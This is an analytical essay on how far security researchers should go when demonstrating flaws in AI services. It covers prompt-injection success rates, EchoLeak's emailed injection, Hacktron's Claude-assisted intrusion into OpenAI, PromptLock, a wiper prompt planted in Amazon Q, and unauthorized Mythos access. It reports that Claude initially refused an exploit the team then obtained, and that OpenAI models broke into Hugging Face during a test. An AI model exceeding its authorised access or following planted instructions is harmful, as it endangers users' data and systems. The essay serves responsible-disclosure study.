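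This does not show how many users are affected. Some services store business customers' conversations separately from everyone else's, so the flaw may not reach them. The researcher can check this with a third test account on a business plan, if one is available. The vendor can also check by reading the code that is supposed to verify who owns a conversation.

The same method can work where a whole database is exposed. If anybody can sign up for the service, the researcher can type a marker into the chatbot and then search the exposed records for that marker alone. Finding it proves that the database contains live conversations, and the researcher has read only their own. The search still sends a query to somebody else's database, so it is more intrusive than a test that uses only the service's normal pages.

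### Measuring how often a prompt injection works

The same prompt injection may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. One success is enough to prove that the assistant can follow a planted instruction. The success rate helps show how serious the flaw is, and it sometimes affects whether a researcher is paid. OpenAI's safety bounty, for example, requires injections against an agent to work at least half the time.

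Suppose a researcher connects an assistant to a test mailbox, plants a marker in one message and an injection in another, and counts a success whenever the marker reaches an address they control. In 20 fresh conversations it works 9 times, a rate of 45%. With so few trials the true rate could be quite different. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. One standard formula for it, Wilson's, is:

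(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.45), n is the number of trials (20), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is 0.458 ± 0.200, or about 26% to 66%.

OpenAI's threshold of 50% lies well inside that range, so 9 successes in 20 do not settle whether the injection meets it. The researcher would need 15 successes in 20 for the whole interval to lie above 50%. If the observed rate stayed at 45%, it would take nearly 400 trials for the whole interval to fall below 50%. OpenAI's announcement does not give a number of trials, so it is sensible to report every attempt, including the failures.

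The count is only useful if the trials were fair. The researcher should fix the number of trials in advance, use the same text each time and start a new conversation for each attempt. They should also record the date and the model, because vendors update models without much notice. The trials all run on the researcher's own accounts, so greater certainty takes some time and computing but doesn't expose anyone else.

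A success rate below 50% can still be dangerous, because an attacker can send more than one message. If each attempt independently had a 45% chance of success, five attempts would give about a 95% chance of at least one success. OpenAI's threshold is useful for sorting reports, but an injection that falls short of it may still be worth fixing.

### Where three research teams stopped

In January 2025 the cloud security company Wiz examined the internet-facing systems of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, and found a database that anyone could open without a password. Its researchers listed the tables, one of which contained more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys in plain text. Wiz wrote that it had run no intrusive queries "beyond enumeration", meaning listing what is there.

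Press reports suggest that Wiz saw somewhat more than a list. Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online* reported that the user prompts Wiz viewed were in Chinese, and CyberScoop reported that Wiz's queries had returned information from chat histories, so Wiz had evidently read at least a few strangers' messages. According to Engadget's *Security researchers found a big hole in DeepSeek's security*, Wiz told reporters that it had done only the minimum needed to confirm the finding without intruding further on users' privacy.

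Wiz wrote that an attacker could perhaps have taken passwords and files from the server, depending on how DeepSeek had configured the database, but said it had not tried. Wiz was right to stop there, because DeepSeek could check its own configuration. Reading the messages is harder to justify, since the open tables already proved the flaw and DeepSeek knew what it was logging. Wiz might have shown the same thing by searching for a marker it had typed into DeepSeek's chatbot.

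A brief look still has some merit. Wiz didn't know whom to contact at DeepSeek, but it knew how urgent the matter was because it had seen that the conversations were real. It sent its findings to every company email address and LinkedIn profile it could find. It got no reply, but the database was closed within half an hour.

McHire is a hiring site for McDonald's where a chatbot called Olivia screens job applicants. In June 2025, two independent researchers, Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, got into an old test account for restaurant staff by guessing its very weak password. They applied for a job at the test restaurant and noticed that their application was numbered a little above 64 million. When they changed the number, they could see other people's applications. They reported the flaw on 30 June, and Paradox.ai, which built the chatbot, had fixed it by the next day.

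Carroll and Curry estimated the scale without counting records, by inferring from the number on their own application that there were roughly 64 million earlier applications. That figure is an upper estimate of records, and the number of people is probably lower. Paradox.ai later said the pair had opened seven records, only five of which contained applicants' personal information.

Seven is more than the two or three that British public bodies suggest, and under CISA's model policy the pair would have had to stop at the first applicant's details. They could probably have run a milder test by sending a second application of their own to another restaurant and trying to open it from the test account, though this would have wasted some of the recipient's time. The pair also guessed the password, which many vendors forbid. Anthropic, for instance, prohibits attacks that compromise any account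 the researcher doesn't own.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security firm Aim Labs made public in June 2025, could be demonstrated without any stranger's data. An attacker could exploit it by emailing someone a prompt injection. When the recipient later asked Copilot about a related subject, the assistant could send private information to the attacker without the recipient clicking on anything.

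Researchers can test an attack like this without a real victim by setting up a trial organisation, filling it with invented documents and sending the email from their own account. Aim Labs and Microsoft both said they knew of no affected customers, which is consistent with a demonstration that used only data the researchers controlled. Microsoft still rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers.

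### Whether vendors underrate cautious reports

The main argument for going further is that vendors don't take a report seriously unless it shows real damage. A company may dismiss a flaw as theoretical, pay little for it or leave it unfixed for months. On this view, a researcher who stops early avoids intruding on a few people's privacy but leaves everyone exposed to criminals.

Vendors' payment terms give the argument some support. Microsoft states that well-written reports and functional exploits are more likely to earn a bounty, and that a report without a working exploit may earn only a partial one. Under its standard awards, a complete report of a critical flaw earns $5,000 and an incomplete one $500. Anthropic requires a working proof of concept and may close theoretical reports from automated scanners or AI. Someone who lives on bounties therefore has a reason to prove as much as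 possible, although these terms aren't evidence of how often vendors misjudge a cautious report.

However, vendors mostly ask for evidence they can reproduce, and a marker test between two accounts provides it. Researchers can explain the impact in words. Microsoft asks them to describe how an attacker could exploit the issue, and the agencies that issued the July 2026 guidance describe an ideal report as a "minimized proof of concept" with a write-up and an assessment of the impact. EchoLeak, for example, received a critical rating from the vendor even though no customer had been harmed.

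Some flaws look trivial until someone combines them, so Anthropic accepts several vulnerabilities in one report when the researcher needs to chain them to demonstrate impact. Chaining makes the proof of concept more complicated, but the researcher can often do it between test accounts, which keeps it from becoming more intrusive.

Researchers can also report in stages. Microsoft invites them to submit a flaw as soon as they find it and may pay more if a working exploit follows within 90 days. If a vendor calls the flaw harmless, the researcher can ask in writing for permission to take the next step. A vendor that believes the flaw is harmless has little reason to refuse. If it refuses and doesn't fix the flaw, the researcher can go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC or hold the vendor to a publication deadline, and neither requires opening anyone's records.

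A 2015 dispute over Instagram shows what can happen when a researcher keeps going after finding a vulnerability. In October of that year, Wes Wineberg found a way to run commands on an Instagram monitoring server exposed to the internet. He reported it to Facebook, Instagram's owner, which paid him $2,500. He had also taken staff account records from the server and cracked several of the weaker passwords.

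Wineberg then found a key to some of Instagram's storage on Amazon's cloud. He used it to find a second key that opened far more, and he downloaded material that included source code and other secret keys. He said he left users' pictures alone because Facebook's rules required researchers to avoid violating privacy.

Alex Stamos, Facebook's chief security officer, called the head of Synack, a security firm where Wineberg did contract work. Stamos said publicly that copying the data was outside the bounty programme, had not helped Facebook understand the flaw, and was unethical. Wineberg replied that Facebook's rules had not clearly prohibited what he did. He had a point, since a clearer rule was possible. A year earlier, Microsoft had told researchers not to take server-side flaws past a proof of concept.

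His better argument was about impact. The first report concerned one neglected server, and only the later steps showed that it led to most of Instagram's storage. A company that repaired the server and overlooked the key would still have been in danger. But once Facebook knew about the key, it could have learned everything the downloads showed by checking what the key opened and finding the second key from there.

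Wineberg didn't submit the storage keys to Facebook until December, several weeks after he found them. If he had reported the first key in October and asked whether he could test it, Facebook could have cancelled it straight away and investigated the rest itself.

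## The intrusion into OpenAI of July 2026, step by step

Hacktron is a security company that sells AI tools for finding software flaws. In 2026 three of its researchers, Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, began looking for vulnerabilities at the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. On 23 July they started examining the software behind OpenAI's public help forum. Two days later they used an employee's account to propose a change to OpenAI's internal source code. OpenAI fixed its part of the problem the same day and later paid the researchers $6,500.

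Most of the public information about the case comes from *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), by the same three people under their online names, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob. OpenAI has not publicly described the flaw in its sign-in system, as The Hacker News pointed out in September. Outsiders therefore can't check how many accounts the flaw exposed or whether anyone else had found it earlier.

### From the forum to the source code

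OpenAI's forum runs on Discourse, a widely used forum program, and is hosted by the company that makes it. Members can sign in with their OpenAI accounts. The researchers suspected that anyone who controlled the forum could use this sign-in connection to get into other OpenAI services, and they needed control of the forum to find out. So before they had broken into anything, they were already planning to pivot from the forum to those services.

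The researchers got in by uploading an image. Discourse passes some images to an outside image-processing library, and a flaw in that library allowed a specially prepared image to run commands on the server. *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto* (Cornelißen, 2026) compared the researchers' account with the published security notices and found that the flaw had been public since May. A fixed version of the library existed, but Discourse's copy came from a Linux distribution that had not yet adopted the fix.

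The sign-in flaw, which was OpenAI's own, let whoever controlled the forum take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had signed in there, without those people clicking on anything. Some of these users were OpenAI employees, and at least one had linked Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to the company's code on GitHub. This connector gave the researchers access to an internal repository. Other connectors could have led to Slack or email in the same way.

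Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, puts most of the blame on this design. He argues that a community forum login should never open staff's work accounts, and that an intruder could have used any other service with the same sign-in. He is probably right about the cause, since without the sign-in flaw a break-in at the forum would not have spread beyond it. But OpenAI's responsibility for the design doesn't determine how far the researchers were entitled to go.

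### Claude's part and the cost

On 23 July the team asked Claude Opus 4.8, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, to inspect the image library for security problems, and the model found that the correction was missing. The next day the model wrote an exploit, but it worked only with a standard memory protection switched off. Several more sessions failed to make it reliable against Discourse's normal settings.

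Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that evening. The team gave it the same problem. Within three hours it had an exploit that worked on a local computer, and it then adapted the exploit to the kind of server Discourse uses. Claude initially refused to write an exploit for use against someone else's live system.

The team also ran the exploit against its own Discourse-hosted forum and read a harmless system file to show that it worked. Although this demonstration ran on Discourse's machines, it was fairly mild because it didn't involve another customer's forum. It was enough to prove the Discourse flaw, so the only reason to enter OpenAI's forum as well was to see where it led.

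According to Cornelißen, the researchers wrote that the hacking was not fully autonomous and that skilled human guidance remained important. People chose OpenAI as the target, suspected the sign-in route and decided when to stop. Claude mainly shortened the time it took to turn an idea into a working program.

Trent says the team's whole campaign against services that use the same image library cost under $3,000 in tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. The OpenAI part presumably cost less. Earlier in 2026, Pedhapati spent $2,283 on a single exploit for an outdated version of the Chrome browser, according to Hacktron's *Security research & insights*. That exploit took a week and about 20 hours of human help in total, given when the model got stuck.

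Matt Fredrikson, who runs the AI security firm Gray Swan, told TechCrunch that anyone could break into a company like OpenAI with tools costing $200 a month, as Сизов (2026) reported in *Дослідники використали Claude з Anthropic для злому OpenAI*. This seems overstated, because the token bill leaves out the working time of three specialists, who had already studied Discourse. Still, criminals with similar skills can afford the same tools, and Opus 5 was available to them too. Vendors therefore have less time to fix a flaw, which makes early reporting more important.

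### The hours of 25 July

The table follows the researchers' timeline for 25 July, which was a Saturday.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Whose systems or accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 05:00–06:00 | Hacktron runs commands on the forum's server and gains administrator access | Discourse's server, OpenAI's forum and its members |
| 08:00–10:00 | Having confirmed that the forum leads to other OpenAI products, Hacktron files a report through Bugcrowd | OpenAI's sign-in system |
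| 13:30–15:30 | Hacktron enters employee accounts, creates the pull request, updates its report and contacts friends at OpenAI | OpenAI employees and an internal code repository |
| About 15:30 | Hacktron stops all testing | None |
| 22:49 | OpenAI confirms a fix | OpenAI's sign-in system |

Hacktron reported the image flaw to Discourse the same day, though the timeline does not include the hour. Discourse replied on Sunday and had a fix ready on Monday.

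Some accounts reverse the order of events. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026) states that the team got into the code repository before reporting anything, and Trent also puts the report last. In the researchers' timeline, the first report came several hours before they entered the employee accounts. The order affects how to judge the pull request, which would have been part of the original evidence if Hacktron had made it before reporting. OpenAI already had a report by then, so the pull request only added to it.

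Sources also disagree about how many accounts the team took over. *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) and *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (CBS News, 2026) both mention one employee's account. But rootxharsh and colleagues, who are in the best position to know, write that they compromised the ChatGPT accounts of "multiple" employees. Both versions can be true if the team entered several accounts and used only one for the pull request. One account was enough to show that employees were exposed, so entering another needed its own justification, such as the first not being connected to the code.

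### Whether the later access was necessary

OpenAI confirmed the fix about 14 hours after the first report, so the report must have arrived shortly before 09:00 UTC, or about 2 a.m. on Saturday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Hacktron began entering employee accounts at 6:30 a.m. San Francisco time, when OpenAI had had less than five hours overnight on a weekend to respond.

Hacktron said it continued in order to demonstrate the practical impact, and there are some good arguments for this. The first report involved a forum that another company hosted and that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded. A busy reviewer might have closed the report on those grounds, but nobody at OpenAI could dismiss an unexpected pull request in the company's own code. The flaw was also urgent because it exposed everyone who had signed in to the forum.

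By using employee accounts, the researchers also learned whether extra checks on staff accounts would stop the takeover or keep Codex from reaching the code, which they could not have learned from their own accounts. Companies often have such checks, and if they had worked here, the vulnerability would have been much less serious for OpenAI itself.

The team had already confirmed the effect on other OpenAI products before it filed the first report. OpenAI could work out the rest itself. It could repeat the takeover on a test account and use its own records to check which employees had signed in to the forum, which of them had connected Codex to internal code, and whether staff accounts had extra protection. A further step is hard to justify when the vendor can easily establish the same thing alone.

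The researchers could also have demonstrated almost the whole chain on themselves. They could have signed in to the forum with their own OpenAI account, connected that account's Codex to an empty repository they owned, and then taken over the account through the forum. A pull request in their own repository would have shown that control of the forum led to control of someone's code. This would still have required breaking into the forum, but it would have left the employees alone.

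Urgency was a good reason to get someone's attention at OpenAI quickly. The team messaged friends there on X, but only in the afternoon, once it had the pull request. It could have sent the same messages in the morning with the first report.

The speed of the fix doesn't show that the pull request was necessary. OpenAI confirmed the fix about seven hours after the team stopped, but by then the team had also contacted people directly, and it was daytime in California. The pull request, the direct contact or the time of day could explain the quick response. The researchers should probably have stopped at the first report and offered to go further if OpenAI asked. Their case for going further would be stronger if OpenAI had ignored them for several days, though even then they could have gone to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.

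### Why the researchers chose a pull request

Hacktron used the employee's Codex account to create a pull request in OpenAI's main internal repository. A pull request is a proposed change that doesn't alter the program unless somebody reviews and accepts it. Trent reports that this one changed only a README, a text file that describes a project.

The researchers wrote that they wanted to prove their access "without allowing ourselves to learn any sensitive information". Their pull request proved that they could write to the repository, and OpenAI could find it there with the time and the account attached, so they didn't have to keep any code as evidence. A screenshot of source code would have proved that they could read it, but it would also have given them confidential code. Unlike these researchers, Wes Wineberg downloaded Instagram's source code and secret keys in 2015.

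Hacktron demonstrated somewhat less than "write access" might suggest, because an intruder who can propose a change still has to get it past the reviewers before it reaches any product. A malicious proposal under a trusted colleague's name might well have had a better chance of passing review than one from a stranger, but Hacktron rightly did not test this.

The pull request still affected other people. It appeared under the name of an employee who had not written it or agreed to take part. Until OpenAI connected it with the report, colleagues could have thought the employee was careless or acting improperly. Security staff may also have had to check what else that account had done.

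It also changed a production system, one the company uses for its real work. A new pull request adds an entry to the repository, and in many companies it also starts automated tests and notifies other developers. The July 2026 guidance on disclosure policies suggests prohibiting researchers from making changes, which would include even a harmless edit to a README.

The researchers also published the pull request's number, 1,186,742, although they removed the link at OpenAI's request. GitHub numbers a repository's pull requests and issues in a single sequence, so the number gives competitors a rough idea of how much work goes through OpenAI's main repository. The disclosure is minor, but the researchers could have proved their point to OpenAI without publishing the number.

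The pull request combines very mild forms of two of the most intrusive kinds of demonstration, pivoting to another system and changing data. It was a careful way to prove access to the repository, but that doesn't mean the researchers needed to be there. Entering the accounts also carried risks that the choice of proof could not remove. For example, ChatGPT normally lists a user's past conversations beside the current one, so opening an employee's account in a browser can reveal what that person has been working on.

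Bradbury writes that the team deliberately avoided viewing sensitive information. OpenAI has the logs to check this and did not dispute it in its published comment on the award. Whether the team viewed sensitive information is also a question for the forum, where an administrator can normally see members' email addresses and private messages. Most of those members had no connection to OpenAI beyond using its products.

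### The forum's scope and the $6,500 award

OpenAI paid the award on 1 September. In an attached comment, the company stated that it had explicitly excluded testing against the Discourse-hosted forum from its bug bounty, and that the award "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse". The researchers printed this comment in their timeline without a reply.

The Hacker News included OpenAI's statement in its news story, while Сизов wrote in his that the team had carried out the attack as part of OpenAI's bounty programme. The team did report its findings and receive payment through the programme, but the way it gained access was not part of the programme.

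The forum is arguably OpenAI's responsibility because it has an OpenAI web address, OpenAI invites its customers there, and OpenAI connected it to its own sign-in system. A criminal would not have cared which company owned the server. Excluding such a site from testing can leave a route into the company that no outsider is allowed to examine, and here that route led to the source code.

But the exclusion was clear, and OpenAI had a good reason for it. Discourse owned the server, so OpenAI could not have authorised an attack on it, whatever the web address. A researcher who suspected the sign-in link could have told OpenAI and asked for a supervised test. Hacktron already had its own Discourse forum, which might have been suitable for the test if OpenAI had agreed to connect it.

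OpenAI paid the researchers for demonstrating the sign-in flaw, but in its comment it disowned their method, which was to control the forum. This was probably a sensible compromise. Refusing to pay could have discouraged the next finder from reporting, and paying without comment could have looked like permission to attack other companies' servers. However, researchers can't tell from the award whether OpenAI's safe harbor would have covered Hacktron's use of the employee accounts. OpenAI's comment doesn't mention its 2024 rule that researchers must test from their own accounts.

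Discourse's published response was about the repair. Discourse issued a security notice with instructions for people who run their own forums, and it isolated image processing more strictly from the rest of the program. OpenAI's award could not settle any claim Discourse might have had over the use of its server.

Hacktron's $6,500 award was generous compared with the programme's recent payouts, but it was less than a tenth of the maximum. OpenAI's highest possible reward has been $100,000 since March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025). Later that year, CyberMaterial's *ChatGPT Flaw Exposed Core Infrastructure* (2025) reported that the average recent payout was under $800 and that the largest publicly listed since May was $5,000.

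Trent cites a commentator, Theo Jaffee, who guessed that the researchers' access could have sold for a thousand times what they were paid. Trent doesn't vouch for the figure, but he thinks the gap is a problem because others who find such flaws might sell their access instead of reporting it. That risk could justify a larger reward for the sign-in flaw. But a reward that rose with how far the researcher had gone would encourage people to break into employee accounts. OpenAI could avoid this by basing the reward on how much damage its own investigation finds was possible.

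Hacktron may also have gained business from its work. According to an undated banner on its website, above Pedhapati's *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit*, OpenAI is partnering with the company to find vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems. The banner isn't evidence that Hacktron had permission in July. It reported through the public bounty then, and OpenAI later said the forum was excluded.

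### Thousands of uploads to other services

The image library is part of many other products, and Hacktron spent the following months looking for the same kind of flaw elsewhere. *HEIF Heist*, Hacktron's web page about this campaign, lists Slack, Meta and GitHub Enterprise among the affected services and products. It also says that some attempts to run commands succeeded "only after thousands of image uploads", but it doesn't identify the services that received them, and the remark isn't specifically about OpenAI's forum.

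Cornelißen reports that image processing crashed repeatedly during the campaign and that, as far as Hacktron knew, only Shopify noticed. This could suggest that the tests did little harm. Large services process enormous numbers of pictures and usually restart a crashed program automatically. Three thousand uploads over two days would average about one a minute, which is very little traffic for a company like Slack.

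The number of uploads is a poor measure of the load, however, because a picture that crashes the program can make other people's uploads fail or wait while the program restarts. The effect may be greater on a smaller service, which may have only a few copies of the program running. If nobody was watching for crashes, their effect on users wasn't being measured. The silence shows that most companies' monitoring missed the activity, which is a useful finding about their defences, but it doesn't show that the testing was harmless.

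Privacy is a more serious concern. Hacktron explains that such flaws can return pieces of the server's memory, including other users' data, even when an attacker can't run commands. A long series of attempts could therefore expose fragments of other users' files without the researcher choosing to open anything. Hacktron doesn't say on its page how often this happened or what the team did with any such data.

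The need for so many attempts depended on the product. Researchers can crash their own installation of GitHub Enterprise as often as they like, but each failed attempt on Slack happens on the service customers are using. Hacktron's exploits also had to fit the version of the library in use. The operator can look up that version in a few minutes, while outsiders can only infer it.

An operator might dismiss a report that only identifies an old version of a library, especially if nobody has shown that the flaw can be exploited in that setting. A researcher could answer much of that objection by demonstrating a working exploit on a private copy of the same library. The researcher could then ask the operator for a test server, or for permission to continue within an agreed limit on uploads. If the live service crashed, that would be a reason to stop and contact the operator, even if the exploit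 had not yet worked.

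## Why a researcher's exploit and a criminal's can be the same

The image that Hacktron uploaded to OpenAI's forum would have worked just as well for a thief. An exploit works by giving a program input that triggers a flaw, which makes the program do something its owner never intended. This happens regardless of who sent the input or why.

Researchers and criminals also tend to do the same things right after getting in. A researcher who can run commands on a server usually checks which account they have, what the machine is for and what it connects to, because the report has to describe how serious the flaw is. A criminal checks the same things to plan a theft. Hacktron filed its first report about three hours after taking over the forum. Until then, anyone watching the logs would have seen an outsider looking for a way into OpenAI accounts, with no sign that a report was coming.

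### What defenders see before a report arrives

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion as the defenders saw it, when they didn't yet know who was responsible. The company hosts other people's AI models and datasets. In July, its monitoring system detected an intruder who had run code on a machine that processes uploaded datasets, collected passwords and keys, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

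Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the exposed credentials. It also began replacing other credentials as a precaution, hired outside forensic specialists and went to the police. Five days after Hugging Face published its account, OpenAI announced that its models had broken in during an internal test, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, then said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

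The response was still the right one. Suppose a full response costs a company $50,000 in staff time and lost service, and a criminal intrusion that nobody stops costs it $5 million. Responding is worthwhile unless the company is at least 99% sure that the intruder is a researcher, because a 1% chance of losing $5 million is an expected loss of $50,000, the same as the cost of responding. These figures are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them, because ignoring a real attack usually costs far more than responding to a false alarm.

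Even researchers who touch no private data create work for the defenders until they report. They can reduce that work by listing the accounts, addresses and times of the test in their reports, so that staff can separate it from everything else in the logs. But the defenders can't stop investigating just because someone says they are a researcher, since an extortionist's first message may also describe a flaw and offer to help.

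### Signs that are cheap or costly to fake

Several things can distinguish a researcher from a criminal after the break-in, but most of them can be done either in a way that anyone could imitate or in a way that would put a criminal at a disadvantage.

| Sign | Cheap to fake | Costly to fake |
|---|---|---|
| Prior permission | Citing a public disclosure policy | Written consent that the vendor can find in its own records |
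| Conduct after entry | Labelling the activity as a test | Stopping at the first proof and leaving no way back in |
| Data kept | Promising that the copies are gone | Never having made any |
| Speed of the report | Reporting soon after copying the data | Reporting before copying any |
| Name | An invented name or a new online handle | A name and employer that the vendor can verify |
| Demands | Politely asking for a reward before giving details | Giving full details without conditions |

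Most signs of good intent that are hard to fake require a criminal to give up the proceeds of the break-in. A verified name is an exception, because a thief who gives one can keep the data but is much easier to arrest. Accepting a bounty does not count as demanding payment, provided the vendor offered it in advance and the researcher has already handed over the details of the vulnerability.

### What a prompt report gives up

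Economists call an action a signal when it reveals something about a person because it would cost other kinds of people more. A prompt report can work in this way. Suppose the data on a platform would sell for $200,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, and the vendor pays a bounty of $6,500, as OpenAI paid Hacktron. A criminal who has just broken in has three main options:

| What the criminal does | Income |
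|---|---|
| Copies the data, sells it and reports nothing | $200,000 |
| Reports promptly and copies nothing | $6,500 |
| Copies the data, reports the flaw and sells the data anyway | $206,500 |

A criminal who reports promptly without copying anything gives up $193,500, while an honest researcher gives up nothing because they would never have sold the data. The vendor can therefore learn a good deal about the reporter's intent from such a report. It learns much less from a report made after the data is copied, since the criminal keeps the $200,000 and collects the bounty as well.

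Reporting a flaw destroys the value of some things a criminal might sell. Access is worth little once the vendor fixes the flaw, and a stolen password is useless once its owner changes it. But private conversations and source code keep much of their value after a fix, so it matters most that researchers leave those alone.

A report made after copying data is somewhat more believable under a verified name, because a thief who gives one risks conviction. Suppose a conviction would cost the thief the equivalent of $500,000, and reporting under a real name raises the probability of conviction by *q*. Reporting then pays only if the $6,500 gain from it exceeds $500,000 × *q*. This requires *q* to be below 1.3%, so most thieves would do better to stay silent. Wes Wineberg copied Instagram's source code and reported his findings under his own name, which gave Facebook some reason to believe that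 he wasn't a thief, but it could not confirm that he had kept no copies.

Protecting the people described in the data is one reason for researchers not to copy it. Another is that the vendor can't observe whether they delete the copy. Even if a researcher deletes it the same evening and never misuses it, the vendor has to assume that the data is compromised and may have to warn its customers about a risk that no longer exists.

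The rule works best when the vendor can check that the researcher followed it. A small company that keeps no logs can't tell from a report whether the researcher copied data first. Researchers can partly make up for this by choosing a demonstration that gives them nothing worth selling, such as a marker in their own second account. Hacktron's pull request also gave the team nothing worth selling, but they entered employee accounts to make it, so OpenAI also had to check its logs for what they had seen there.

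The argument holds only if the intruder wants money. Someone who breaks in for publicity loses nothing by leaving the data alone. An intelligence service may want a single document or months of quiet access, and a $6,500 bounty is irrelevant to it. It could read a few pages on screen without leaving traces of a bulk download, and it would not normally report the vulnerability.

An honest but careless researcher might copy far too much and look like a thief. Reporting promptly and copying nothing is good evidence that someone isn't stealing, but it doesn't prove that they were careful, because they might still have crashed a service that people relied on.

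A bounty can be useful even when a thief collects it. If the data would sell for only $3,000, the thief earns more by reporting the flaw than by selling the data and staying silent, so the vendor at least learns what to fix. But the thief would earn the most, $9,500, by doing both, so the vendor's users may still lose their privacy.

### PromptLock and the missing label

On 27 August 2025 the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it called PromptLock. Ransomware locks people's files so that attackers can demand payment. PromptLock used a language model running on local hardware to write its harmful code as it ran, and could copy files out and encrypt them. ESET had found Windows and Linux versions on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for antivirus programs to check.

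The program came from a team at New York University. Md Raz, a doctoral student and lead author of the team's paper, said the team uploaded it to VirusTotal during final testing, according to CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*. ESET had known only that the uploader was in the United States. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* puts the discovery of the program's origin two days after the announcement, but ESET dated its own update 3 September, a week after the announcement.

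ESET was partly right about PromptLock. It had seen no attacks and had described the program from the start as a proof of concept or unfinished work. When it learned who had written the program, it said its findings were still valid. That was reasonable for its findings about what the program could do, because antivirus software has to recognise ransomware whoever wrote it. A criminal who got hold of the university's version could have learned from it or tried to adapt it.

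The team's account of its precautions is harder to accept in full. Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Ransomware 3.0* that the program had never left "controlled test environments" and that they had released "no usable ransomware samples". They ran their experiments in isolation, and nobody has reported a victim. But the team's upload to VirusTotal put the file where security companies could find it, and ESET did. The paper's statement is true if it means that the program was never used against anybody, but misleading if it means that outsiders could not get the file. Raz told CyberScoop that the team had withheld many of its scripts and other materials for fear that attackers would use them, which makes the upload look more like an oversight than a policy.

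The researchers had not entered anyone's system, taken any data or demanded any money, so there was no break-in to show whether the program was a criminal's. They settled the question by coming forward with evidence a criminal would have found hard to fake: their names, a university's confirmation of the project and a paper describing a closely matching program.

The researchers could have avoided some trouble by putting a project name and a contact address in the program. Any criminal could add such a label, so ESET should not have trusted it without checking. The label would still have been useful, because ESET could have written to the university and confirmed it before announcing anything.

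### The warning in Amazon Q

In July 2025 an intruder added an instruction to delete users' files and cloud resources to Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant that many programmers use in their code editor. Amazon then sent the instruction to customers in an official release.

The intruder told 404 Media that they wanted to expose Amazon's AI "security theater" (*Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*). SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) reports their claim that they submitted a pull request on 13 July and received administrator credentials. The altered version came out on 17 July. People had installed the extension more than 964,000 times over its whole history, but far fewer may have received the altered version.

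The intruder claimed to have made the instruction defective on purpose, as a warning. *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), published by AWS, Amazon's cloud division, confirms that a syntax error stopped the malicious code from running. AWS calls the intruder a "threat actor" and does not say whether the error was deliberate. An intruder who meant to wipe people's computers could have made the same error by mistyping.

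Even if the intruder was telling the truth, the demonstration was reckless. The intruder relied on their own error to protect strangers' files and did not control the software after Amazon released it. A harmless comment in the code would have proved the same access. Hacktron's proposed change to a README file a year later was much safer in this respect because nobody had accepted it.

The intruder showed few of the signs of good faith that a criminal would be unlikely to copy. They had no permission, gave no public name and let the change reach customers, and neither AWS nor the press mentions them reporting the change to Amazon before the release. They don't appear to have demanded money or stolen data, which is some evidence that they weren't an ordinary thief. But someone who wants to embarrass a company gives up little by leaving its data alone, so this is only weak evidence that they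 were acting responsibly.

They also said they wanted to see whether Amazon would publicly admit to its poor security. Amazon wasn't especially forthcoming. AWS published its first notice on the evening of 23 July, after 404 Media's story that morning, and wrote that someone had "attempted" an unapproved change. Its revised notice acknowledges that customers received the code. McLaughlin criticised the delay in *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool*. But a private report with a publication deadline would have tested Amazon's openness equally well, without sending anything to its customers.

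### Curiosity about Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations in April 2026 because it considered the model too good at hacking for general release. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of outsiders had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. The group met in a private channel on the chat service Discord. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed the model's location with the help of information from an earlier leak at another company.

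The group's source told Bloomberg that its members were interested in "playing around with new models, not wreaking havoc with them", according to Gizmodo. The Decoder adds that they used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. This may well be true, but building websites attracts less attention than hacking, so it fits a cautious criminal nearly as well as a hobbyist.

A rule that only forbids copying data has a gap, as this case shows. The group may have copied nothing from Anthropic, but it gained the use of the model, which was what it wanted, and it kept that benefit by continuing to use Mythos. The signalling argument should therefore depend on whether an intruder has given up what made the access valuable, which on an AI platform may be the model itself.

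The group gave Bloomberg good evidence that its access was real, including screenshots and a live demonstration, The Next Web reported. But a demonstration for a journalist is not a report to the vendor. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems and had no evidence so far of any impact on the company. The group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg's story appeared. A researcher who found the same gap could have stopped after the first successful request and told Anthropic.

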